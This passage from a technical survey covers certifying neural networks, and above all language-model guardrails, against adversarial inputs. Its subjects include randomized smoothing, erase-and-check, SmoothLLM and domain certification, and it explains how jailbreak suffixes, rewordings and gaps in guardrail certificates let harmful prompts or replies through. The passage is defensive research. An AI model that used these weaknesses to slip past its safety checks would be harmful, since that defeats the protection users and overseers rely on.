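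The sentence classifiers come closest to a guarantee about refusal. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier takes 30 of those numbers as input. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The property is that the classifier recognizes every point in the box as the same kind of query.

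α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, and 61 percent of the properties were false. Some of the counterexamples may be points that no sentence produces. On the other hand, a proof says nothing about a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. The specification begins after the language model has done its work, so it cannot say which sentences the guarantee covers.

### The largest transformers

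The largest transformer with reported bounds on its final output is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when each number in the prompt's embeddings can change by up to 0.002. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

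GPT-2 has 50,257 possible next tokens, too many to bound individually, so the main test covered only the 20 most likely. For 45 of 50 prompts, the method certified that the top token stays ahead of the other 19, taking about 18 seconds per prompt. Adding a cruder bound for the rest of the vocabulary reduced the number to 20 of 50. The same method certified 95 of 100 short sentences for BERT-tiny, a two-layer model with 4.4 million parameters that labels text as positive or negative, in 0.7 seconds each.

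These certificates are weaker than the proofs in the contest. The method approximates the network by a linear function around the prompt and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues call their results sound, but for final outputs they estimate this allowance from sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor (2 for GPT-2). They also derive an allowance that is guaranteed to be large enough, but on a four-layer toy transformer it was 75 to 2,000 times the estimate. An allowance that large would probably make most of the certificates impossible.

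An attack found no counterexample in 450 tests across the two models, which is encouraging, but an attack can miss violations. Strictly sound bounds don't scale as far. In the same experiments, α-CROWN certified 80 percent of sentences on a slightly modified BERT-tiny, taking about 11 seconds per sentence. Liu and colleagues used sound linear bounds to test models including TinyBERT, another compressed language model.

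*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also describes verification at the scale of GPT-2, for one behavior: closing an open quotation mark. The verified component was built for the purpose, and the mechanism that the original model learned for this task remains unverified.

Spreading the work over several processors has saved memory but has not yet extended the range of networks that tools can verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two methods with two graphics processors. Dividing the calculations halved peak memory on their widest network but produced the looser bounds already described. In the other method, which divides only the storage, each processor keeps half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it.

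Dividing storage across processors gave the same bounds as using one processor and cut peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 percent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for a photo classifier from an earlier contest, but tools can already handle that benchmark with one processor. Adding more processors would bring diminishing returns, because each must still hold all the intermediate results of the bound calculation.

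### The distance to a deployed language model

Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. Verification time can also grow much faster than model size. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang, Huang and colleagues bounded only which token each attention head in the second layer attends to most. This took about 45 minutes per prompt, compared with 22 seconds for the same task on GPT-2 small.

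The gap in the perturbation set may be harder to close. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 in the embeddings is only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbor. The set around a prompt therefore contains only one text, the prompt itself, and someone typing into a chatbot cannot submit any of the other embeddings in the set.

When a perturbation set does contain other texts, invariance is often false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word in each sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21 percent of cases. In those cases, even a perfect verifier could only refute invariance. A property about refusal could tolerate some of these changes, since a model can refuse in many different words, but it would have to cover a whole reply instead of one token.

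Because text consists of discrete tokens, checking every input is sometimes possible. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants with exactly one token changed. Running the model on all of them would show whether any given property of the next token holds for that set. But there are about 480 billion variants with two tokens changed, and about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts.

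*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may need about as many queries as there are inputs. A verifier that also uses the weights could need far fewer steps, but it requires a compact mathematical description of X, which the refusal example lacks.

### How much a proof around one input covers

Most points around an image are images that someone could submit, unlike the points around a prompt, so these proofs are useful against an attacker who alters an image slightly. They are much less useful for new images, because the neighborhoods that Geng and colleagues measured are very small. Even if someone proved invariance around every seven in a training set, the next handwritten seven would most likely fall outside all of those neighborhoods.

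The verified region can be tiny even when the change to the input is a natural one. In one contest benchmark, which uses indoor photographs taken by a robot, the properties cover how the pixels change when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter and the rotations a four-thousandth of a degree, so a robot would leave the verified region almost as soon as it moved.

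Enough local proofs can still support a broader claim. For one contest benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, labels 83.5 percent of the test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of all test images, its label is correct and provably stays the same when every color value changes by up to 2/255. This percentage is a good estimate of how often both will hold for new photographs from the same source, but neither is guaranteed for any particular photograph.

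Special training made such proofs easier for these classifiers but reduced their accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label over 95 percent of the same photographs correctly. With changes of up to 8/255, the better of two networks on provable invariance was correct on 57.2 percent of images and provably correct on 35.5 percent.

A user could also run the verifier on each input as it arrives. This gives every input its own guarantee of invariance, but each answer takes longer, and the guarantee does not show that the answer is right.

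Geng and colleagues instead propose defining X by activity inside the network. They look for ReLU units that are nearly always on, or nearly always off, for images with a given label. X is the set of inputs that put those units in the same states, which can include images with very different pixels. This also makes the proof easier, because a unit with a fixed state is linear and needs no splitting.

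In the small network with outputs A and B, A − B equals 1.5 − h + 2k. If h is off, the difference is at least 1.5, so the answer is A for every input with u + v ≤ 0. That region is half of the plane, while the earlier proof covered only a square with sides of 0.6. The pattern doesn't need to include k. Geng and colleagues search for the smallest sufficient set of units, because dropping a unit can only make X larger.

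Some patterns don't guarantee one answer. At (0.3, 0.4), h is on and k is off. The point (1, 1) has the same pattern, but its answer is B, so a proof for this pattern would need a further limit on the inputs.

The proof also doesn't establish which inputs match the pattern. To find out how many handwritten sevens match, you have to run the network on a sample of sevens and count. A badly written digit that matches the pattern for "seven" will be labeled a seven even if it is a different digit. If the proven behavior were refusal, the sample would consist of known harmful requests, and an attacker could look for a new request that doesn't match the pattern. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to that request.

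## Robustness certificates from randomized or repeated evaluation

A verifier has to bound what happens inside a network, which becomes impractical as networks grow. Another option is to change the system so that it runs the network many times and a guarantee follows from how it combines the answers. The network can then be any size, and nobody needs to look at its weights.

### Randomized smoothing

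Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result of this kind. The method starts with any classifier (the base classifier) and adds three steps:

1. Make many copies of the input, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

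The result is a smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy of some image "seven" with probability p, and p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays "seven" for every change to the image that is shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius R is about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could turn one black pixel white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

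The formula comes from a worst-case argument. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. We know only that the base classifier labels a share p of the original cloud "seven", so we have to allow for the worst arrangement of those labels. The shift reduces that share the most when the copies labeled "seven" all lie on the side the cloud moves away from. With Gaussian noise, the boundary in this worst case is flat and perpendicular to the shift.

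A share p of the original cloud lies behind this boundary, which puts the boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. After the shift, the share behind it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves "seven" with at least 75 percent of the votes. A shift of 0.64 brings the image to the boundary, where the vote is tied.

The proof holds for any base classifier. It also shows that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the base classifier could have exactly this flat boundary.

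### The sampling error

The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its answer after a tiny change to the image.

Cohen and colleagues estimate p, the probability that the network gives the leading label to a noisy copy of the input, because nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. They run the network on 100 noisy copies to find the leading label, then on 100,000 new copies to get a lower bound on p. This bound is too high with a probability of at most 0.1 percent, so the certificate has at most the same probability of being wrong.

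The number of copies has a large effect on the radius. If 90 of 100 copies get the label "seven", the lower bound on p is about 0.775, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that any chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. But when all the samples agree, reducing the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed to certify the same radius.

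Computation is a bigger problem. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Classifying a photograph without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. But the system declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12 percent of photographs with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but the system may decline to give it.

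### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a system labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. To score well, the base classifier has to recognize images under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this training in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Their system adds noise to an image, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The proof holds for any base classifier, including the diffusion model and ordinary classifier combined. Both were existing public models, with 857 million parameters in total for ImageNet.

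A diffusion model normally removes noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better when the model guessed the clean image in one step. They suspect this is because each further step adds new noise and can destroy information about the original.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The CIFAR-10 figures for the later method come from a classifier that had some additional training.

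| Images | Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22 | 35.5 |

Larger radii require more noise, which makes the system less accurate even when nobody attacks it. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6 percent accurate on its own. In the smoothed system, its accuracy fell to 82.8 percent at the noise level best for a radius of 0.5, and to 60 percent at the level best for a radius of 2. At a radius of 3, some earlier systems with specially trained classifiers did better, with up to 23.4 percent.

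Researchers have since worked on accuracy and speed. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the certificate to a denoiser that takes many steps and adjusts them to the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network around each image. It reports almost ten times faster certification than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

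### Limits for large images

Smoothing is much less effective when every pixel can change a little, which is the kind of perturbation set that most verifiers use. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only 0.5/√150,528. That is about a third of one brightness level out of 255, and an ordinary image file can't record changes smaller than one level.

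A different kind of noise cannot remove this problem. Suppose each of an image's d numbers can change by up to ε, and consider a change that adds ε to some and subtracts ε from the others. A base classifier could multiply each number by the sign of its change and average the results. The change moves this average by ε, while the noise in the average shrinks to σ/√d or less for at least one choice of signs, whatever the distribution of the noise. If σ is much smaller than ε√d, this classifier almost always gives one answer for the original image and another for the changed one, so a certificate based only on the vote can't cover both images.

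For ImageNet and changes of up to 8/255, this argument shows that a 90 percent vote can't give a certificate unless σ is above 1.9, almost twice the difference between black and white. With Gaussian noise, σ would have to be about 9.5. The argument assumes noise that doesn't depend on the image, and it doesn't rule out better certificates that use more information than the vote.

More pixels are less of a problem when the radius is a Euclidean distance. Cohen and colleagues note that the formula for R doesn't include the number of pixels, and that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image whose noise has a quarter of the standard deviation. But the same visible change, such as a brighter patch, also has four times the Euclidean norm in the larger image, so the higher resolution gives no real advantage.

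On small images, smoothing can match a verifier. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2/255 produces a change of length 0.43, so a certificate with radius 0.5 covers all changes of up to 2/255 per number. The smoothed system certifies 65.5 percent of images at radius 0.5 in the table, close to the 66.0 percent that α,β-CROWN proved in the previous section for a specially trained classifier on similar photographs. The smoothed system was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 91.2 percent compared with 83.5. But changes of up to 8/255 per number can have a length of 1.74. The smoothed system certifies 35.5 percent of images at a radius of 1 and no more than that at 1.74, while α,β-CROWN proved invariance for 35.5 percent of images at 8/255.

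### Certified training

The classifiers that did well with α,β-CROWN had gone through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the correct output is the largest for each training example. Certified training uses a fast method, such as interval arithmetic, to bound the outputs over a perturbation set around each example, then adjusts the weights so that the correct output is the largest even in the worst case those bounds allow.

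In the small network from the first section, A − B was at least 0.2 everywhere in the square. Reducing the weight that carries h into B from 2 to 1.5 raises this bound to 0.85. But the network then also outputs A for many inputs outside the square where it used to output B, and B may have been correct for some of them.

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an older form of certified training, using the same small network design for both. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. They think this is because the older method typically pushes many weights to exactly zero, which limits what the network can compute.

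LipNeXt takes a related approach, designing the network to limit how much its outputs can change as the input moves. Suppose each output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The gap between two outputs can then change by at most 2 per unit, so if the top output leads by m, the answer can't change within a distance of m/2. This certificate takes a single run of the network and has no sampling error, and LipNeXt scales the approach to models with a billion parameters. However, it requires building and training a new network, while smoothing works with an existing one.

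### Random changes to a prompt

Gaussian noise doesn't work on text because tokens are discrete, but a system can hide tokens at random instead. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a guardrail classifier, a separate model that flags harmful prompts. The system makes many copies of a prompt, hides each token with probability β, and averages the classifier's scores, where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. It flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold τ.

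Suppose an attacker changes d tokens of a harmful prompt with an average score of p. With probability β^d, the system happens to hide all d of them, and the classifier then sees exactly what it might have seen before the attack. In the worst case, the changed tokens fool the classifier whenever any of them is visible. The average score is therefore still at least

p − (1 − β^d)

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1, so changing one token can lower the average by 0.9, and changing two can lower it by 0.99. With a threshold τ of 0.5, the system couldn't certify even one changed token. They therefore set τ at 0.000046, so a prompt counts as harmful if about one copy in 22,000 counts as harmful. The formula then allows at most four changed tokens. When they raised τ to 0.1, the average certified radius fell to zero.

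On 50 harmful prompts, the system certified robustness to an average of 2.00 changed tokens with GPT-4o as the classifier and 1.82 with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gave 2.02 for GPT-4o and 1.54 for Llama-3-8B. Each certificate took a million samples. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold from scores on ordinary prompts, but they did not separately measure how often the system flags harmless prompts in general.

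These radii are small partly because changing a few words can change what a prompt means. If a request is harmful only because of one verb and its object, replacing those two tokens can make it harmless, and a classifier need not keep flagging it. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that their prompts would keep their meaning through an average of 2.12 arbitrary token changes, so the certificates were already close to that limit.

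The method falls further short on longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the certificates for Llama-3-8B reached only about 4. Raising β to 0.25 increased the certificates to about 7 tokens. Random noise hides important and unimportant words equally often, and Chen and colleagues calculated that certificates using random replacement at the higher noise level could average at most about 8 tokens.

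Some other certificates for text are weaker than they appear. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, also hide tokens at random, but they take a majority vote and recommend keeping 70 percent of the tokens visible. Their theorem is false and contradicts its own proof. Suppose a classifier flags every masked copy of a harmful prompt, but changing one token fools it whenever that token is visible. The token is visible in 70 percent of copies, so most copies are not flagged and the prompt gets through, yet the theorem certifies the prompt against one changed token.

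A valid majority-vote certificate requires hiding more than half of the tokens. It covers at most one changed token when 30 percent of the tokens stay visible, and at most six when 10 percent do. This leaves the model little text to work from, and in the paper's tests, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 68.3 percent with 90 percent of the tokens visible to 34.2 percent with 10 percent visible.

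SmoothLLM, a 2023 defense against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), changes random characters in copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the formal certificate, which assumes that an attacker's added text stops working completely once at least k of its characters change. The certificate then gives the probability that random changes hit at least k of those characters in most copies.

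*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found it false. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and did not reach zero. The paper replaces the assumption with one based on measured success rates. In one example, it assumes that an attack still works at most 5 percent of the time after six or more characters change. Ten copies are then enough to defeat the attack with a probability of at least 95 percent. But this figure is based on known attacks and an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense, so it is a forecast for similar attacks. A new attack could succeed more often.

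### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that runs a guardrail classifier on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them.

Suppose the classifier flags a harmful prompt, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end. Erase-and-check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the classifier on each version. One of these versions is the original prompt, which the classifier flags. The guarantee holds for every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, there is no sampling error.

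A majority vote over the same 21 texts would give a much weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues proved that it could certify against suffixes of at most 10 tokens, because most of the texts would still contain part of any longer suffix.

The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, counting anything the attacker has added, the number of checks is as follows:

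| What the attacker may add | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | about 167,000 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens anywhere | about 1.3 billion |

The third figure is the number of ways to erase zero, one, two or three of the 100 tokens, which is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. Kumar and colleagues tested the case of six separate tokens, which took 28 seconds per prompt with a small classifier. But their harmless prompts averaged only 14 tokens, and a prompt of that length needs about 6,500 checks.

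Checking only some of the shortened versions is faster but gives up the guarantee. Checking a random 30 percent of them caught more than 90 percent of harmful prompts with suffixes from one automated attack, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. A harmful prompt with another suffix might still get through if the sample leaves out the original prompt without the suffix.

The guarantee is limited by the classifier's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. One version of erase-and-check used Llama 2 as the classifier, which flagged 92 percent of 520 such prompts. This version therefore catches at least 92 percent of them after any attack the guarantee covers. Another version used a small, specially trained classifier and flagged all 120 of its test prompts. This improves on using that classifier alone, because an attack that added only 12 tokens had reduced its detection rate to zero. But the test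 prompts came from the same collection as the 400 harmful prompts used in training, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of requests. The test was also small enough that flagging all 120 prompts would not be surprising even with a true miss rate of 2 percent.

False alarms become more likely as the number of checks grows, because one mistaken check is enough to block a harmless prompt. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the two versions still accepted 97 and 98 percent of harmless prompts. These prompts were easy cases, though, such as questions about solar energy or Halloween traditions.

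Erase-and-check can't avoid some false alarms. If the classifier flags "How do I make a bomb", the method also has to block "How do I make a bomb shelter", because the guarantee covers every possible ending. Even a better classifier would have to miss the first prompt to let the second through.

The guarantee also covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords a request, translates it or removes a word, erasing tokens from the new prompt may never recover the original. Covering such prompts requires a certificate that doesn't depend on how the attacker wrote them.

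## Certificates on what a language model says or refuses

The most direct way to cover every wording of a request is to limit the model's replies regardless of the prompt. For refusal in one domain, such as chemical weapons, this means specifying which replies are forbidden.

### What stands in for harm

Harm has no mathematical definition over strings of tokens, so a certificate usually needs a substitute for it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that even the security of code is undecidable in general, so no program can judge it correctly in every case.

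*Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives a full specification of one refusal property. The specification defines exactly how to draw three related questions for a conversation. The model passes "if and only if all three responses are safe", but a person or a program must still judge whether each response is safe.

If another model judges the outputs, its errors become part of the specification. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail classifier, on differently worded refusals. The reply "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" had an average safety score of 0.981 out of 1. But for at least one prompt, its score differed by 0.96 from the score of a longer standard refusal. If this classifier defined the condition P, a plain refusal could count as a violation.

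### Domain certification

Emde and colleagues define what the system is for instead of defining harm. They divide all possible replies into a target domain, a forbidden set F, and a remainder that is off-topic but not worth preventing. For a medical chatbot, F includes instructions for tax fraud but not "The sky is blue" repeated three times, which is harmless and which no attacker would want. A love poem is also harmless, but an operator might forbid poetry to reduce computing costs.

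Their method, called VALID, uses the pair of models from the first section: a general language model L and a small guide model G that knows only the target domain. The guide gives very low probabilities to text about anything else, and it never sees the user's prompt. In full, the system answers a prompt x as follows:

1. L drafts a reply y, which has N tokens.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this reply to x, and G(y), the guide's probability for the same text.
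3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where k is a fixed threshold, the system releases the reply.
4. Otherwise L drafts another reply. After T rejected drafts, the system abstains.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system answers x with y. Then for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof starts with a single draft. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never releases it. If y passes, the probability of drafting it, L(y|x), is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Either way, the probability that a given draft is y and gets released is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With up to T drafts, the probability of releasing y is at most T times this. This bound does not depend on x, so an attacker cannot raise it by changing the prompt.

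A jailbreak normally works by making a forbidden reply more likely. Here, the system rejects the reply if the prompt makes it too likely, so an attacker has to look for a prompt that leads L to give that reply only rarely.

Suppose k = 3 and T = 1, and an off-topic reply has 20 tokens, each with a guide probability of 2^-8 (1 in 256). Then G(y) is 2^-160, and the limit is 2^60 · 2^-160 = 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. For an on-topic reply of the same length with a guide probability of 2^-2 per token, the limit is 2^20. Because this limit is above 1, it doesn't restrict the reply, which is the intended result for on-topic replies.

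Short replies get weaker certificates. An off-topic reply of 5 tokens, with the same guide probability of 2^-8 per token, has a limit of 2^-25, or about 3 × 10^-8.

### From one reply to all forbidden replies

The limit of 2^-100 applies to one exact string of tokens. But the same instructions can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and an attacker would be satisfied with any of them. Adding up the limits for all forbidden replies of 20 tokens gives

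total probability ≤ 2^60 · G(F)

where G(F) is the guide's total probability for those replies. To keep the total below 10^-5, G(F) has to be below about 10^-23. No one could check this by sampling, because it would take far more than 10^23 samples from the guide. If the guide wrote a forbidden reply of this length just once in a million tries, the limit on the total would be about 10^12, which is no limit at all.

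This doesn't mean that the system would often give forbidden replies. In the example, the off-topic reply can be released only if L gives it a probability of at most 2^-100, an average of 1 in 32 per token. Language models usually give the tokens they produce much higher probabilities. An attacker would have to get L to spread its probability over a vast number of unlikely wordings, perhaps by asking for a very strange style. That may be hard, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

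Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total because F is too large and too hard to describe. Their domain certificate instead gives the highest limit for any single reply in F, and they estimate that limit from a finite sample of off-topic replies.

### Results on medical questions

In the main test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide was a model with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from medical research. The off-topic replies came from a general-knowledge dataset with the medical topics removed. The system wrongly rejected 15 percent of medical answers when it used a single draft per prompt and a certificate of 10^-5 for every off-topic reply in the sample.

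Without any restriction, Llama-3-8B scored 73.4 percent on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. The score fell to 66.7 percent with a certificate of 10^-5 and to 47.7 percent with one of 10^-10. To get credit for a question, the model had to choose the right option as usual, and the system had to accept the correct long answer from the dataset. The scores therefore show how often the certificate blocks a correct answer, but they don't measure the quality of answers the system writes itself.

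A certificate of 10^-5 is weak for a busy service. At ten requests per second, a system handles 864,000 a day. If all of them were attacks aimed at one forbidden reply, the certificate would allow that reply about nine times a day. Emde and colleagues estimate that reducing this to once a year would require a certificate of about 10^-9, which would block many more correct answers.

Allowing up to five drafts cut the number of medical answers the system wrongly rejected by about half at most thresholds, and raised the limit only by a factor of five. But this works only if L's drafts vary.

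Using the guide alone would be safer still, but it performs poorly. In a toy task that involved sorting characters, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid output 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the general model.

### What the guide model cannot tell apart

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't measure whether a reply is on topic in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that is asked how often tax reports are due or how often to shower. "Once a year" is a good answer only to the first question, but the guide gives it the same probability in both cases. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

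The medical test mostly avoided this problem because the researchers removed off-topic replies that could also answer a medical question, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on replies of at least ten tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence about short answers, which also have the weakest certificates. A short answer can still be dangerous, for example if it confirms that a procedure will work.

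The guide may also fail to separate sentences that look alike but mean opposite things, such as advice to take a drug and advice to avoid it. The certificate therefore offers little protection against harmful replies within the permitted topic. An attacker might also get L to begin its reply with odd text that raises the guide's probability for what follows. The limit would still hold, because it covers the whole reply, but it would be higher for that reply.

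These weaknesses matter more for refusal in one domain than for a medical chatbot, because domain certification works best when the permitted topic is narrow. A general assistant that must refuse only requests about chemical weapons can discuss almost everything else. Its guide would have to learn from ordinary chemistry, including text about pesticides and industrial accidents, and would probably give much higher probabilities to text about weapons than a medical chatbot's guide would.

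### A fixed judge or several models

Another way to specify harm is to have a program judge the model's replies and to prove claims about its verdicts. For a single prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's reply will pass. Their tool builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and the judge labels each finished reply. Suppose the passing replies found so far have a total probability of 0.93, and the failing ones 0.02. The remaining 0.05 belongs to unfinished replies, which may pass or fail, so the probability of passing is between 0.93 and 0.98. These bounds have no sampling error and hold whenever the search stops.

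They tested five open models on 300 prompts that combined a toxic text to continue with instructions designed to get around safety training. They used an existing toxicity classifier to judge replies, and counted a prompt as safe for a model if at least 90 percent of the probability went to replies that passed. Qwen3-4B was provably safe on 142 prompts and provably unsafe on 54, with the rest undecided. Llama-3.3-70B was provably safe on one and provably unsafe on 279. Each prompt took about two minutes.

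These proofs apply to real models of up to 70 billion parameters, but each one covers a single prompt and only the first 32 tokens of the reply. The tree grows very quickly as replies get longer. An attacker can also use a different prompt, which the proof doesn't cover. A prompt that counts as "safe" in this test can still lead to a toxic reply one time in ten.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that needs no definition of harm. It combines several models, at least s of which should be safe, though nobody has to know which ones. In each round, a randomly chosen model drafts a reply, and the system computes the probability that each model would give that reply. It releases the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it releases nothing in R rounds,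 it abstains.

In any one round, the chance of releasing a particular reply is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average probability assigned by the s safest models. Over R rounds, the probability of releasing an unsafe reply is therefore at most R times those models' average probability of producing one. The proof works for any set of unsafe replies, so the bound holds even if nobody can describe which replies are unsafe.

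Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe reply to some prompt. With s = 2 and R = 10, the combined system's chance is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. This limits the total probability of all unsafe replies, which VALID doesn't do.

However, the method assumes that two models are safe on this prompt, which is most of what a developer would want to prove. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, and expect the method to be more useful against backdoors planted in a minority of the models. The safe models must also assign similar probabilities to the same replies. If the three models in the example never gave the same reply, the system would always abstain, and the replies of even harmless language models may overlap very little.

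### Regions of activations in a guardrail classifier

A guardrail classifier has only one output to certify, its score for how harmful a text is, but it is hard to specify which inputs should get a high score. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) define harmful inputs by their activations. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through a classifier, recorded the activations just before its output layer, and drew a box around these activations. The property to certify is that the classifier flags every point in the box.

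The output layer multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a bias to get a number z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Since a larger z always gives a higher score, the lowest score in the box is at the point with the smallest z. That point has the lower end of each activation's range if its weight is positive and the upper end if it is negative. Calculating the smallest z this way is interval arithmetic, which is exact here because there is only one layer and each activation appears once.

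For example, suppose the classifier takes two activations with weights 2 and −1, no bias, and a threshold of 0.5, so it flags a text when z is above 0. Two harmful texts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 3). Their z values are 2 and 3, so the classifier flags both. But the smallest box containing both points also has a corner at (1, 3), where z is −1. The classifier wouldn't flag a text with those activations, so the box has a hole.

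A tighter shape can remove such holes. If we rotate the box to line up with the two points, it shrinks to the segment between them, where z is never below 2. Kezins and colleagues similarly rotated their boxes to fit the data, and also tried separate boxes around clusters of texts. They tested three classifiers they had trained, based on GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, an older text model. Every version of the boxes still had a hole for all three classifiers.

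Even a box with no holes could miss many harmful texts. A box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained 83 percent of new ones for GPT-2, but only 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to the larger model spreading harmful texts over a wider region, but part of the gap comes from the larger model's box having more dimensions. On any one activation, a new text has about a 2 in 9,900 chance of falling outside the range of the earlier texts, and a single such activation puts it outside the box. If activations varied independently, about 86 percent of new texts would fall inside a box with GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, but only 44 percent would fall inside one with Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096.

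### Whether real prompts reach the holes

A hole matters only if some text produces activations inside it. The worst corner of a box may be a combination of activations that no text can produce, and Kezins and colleagues had no way to turn activations back into text.

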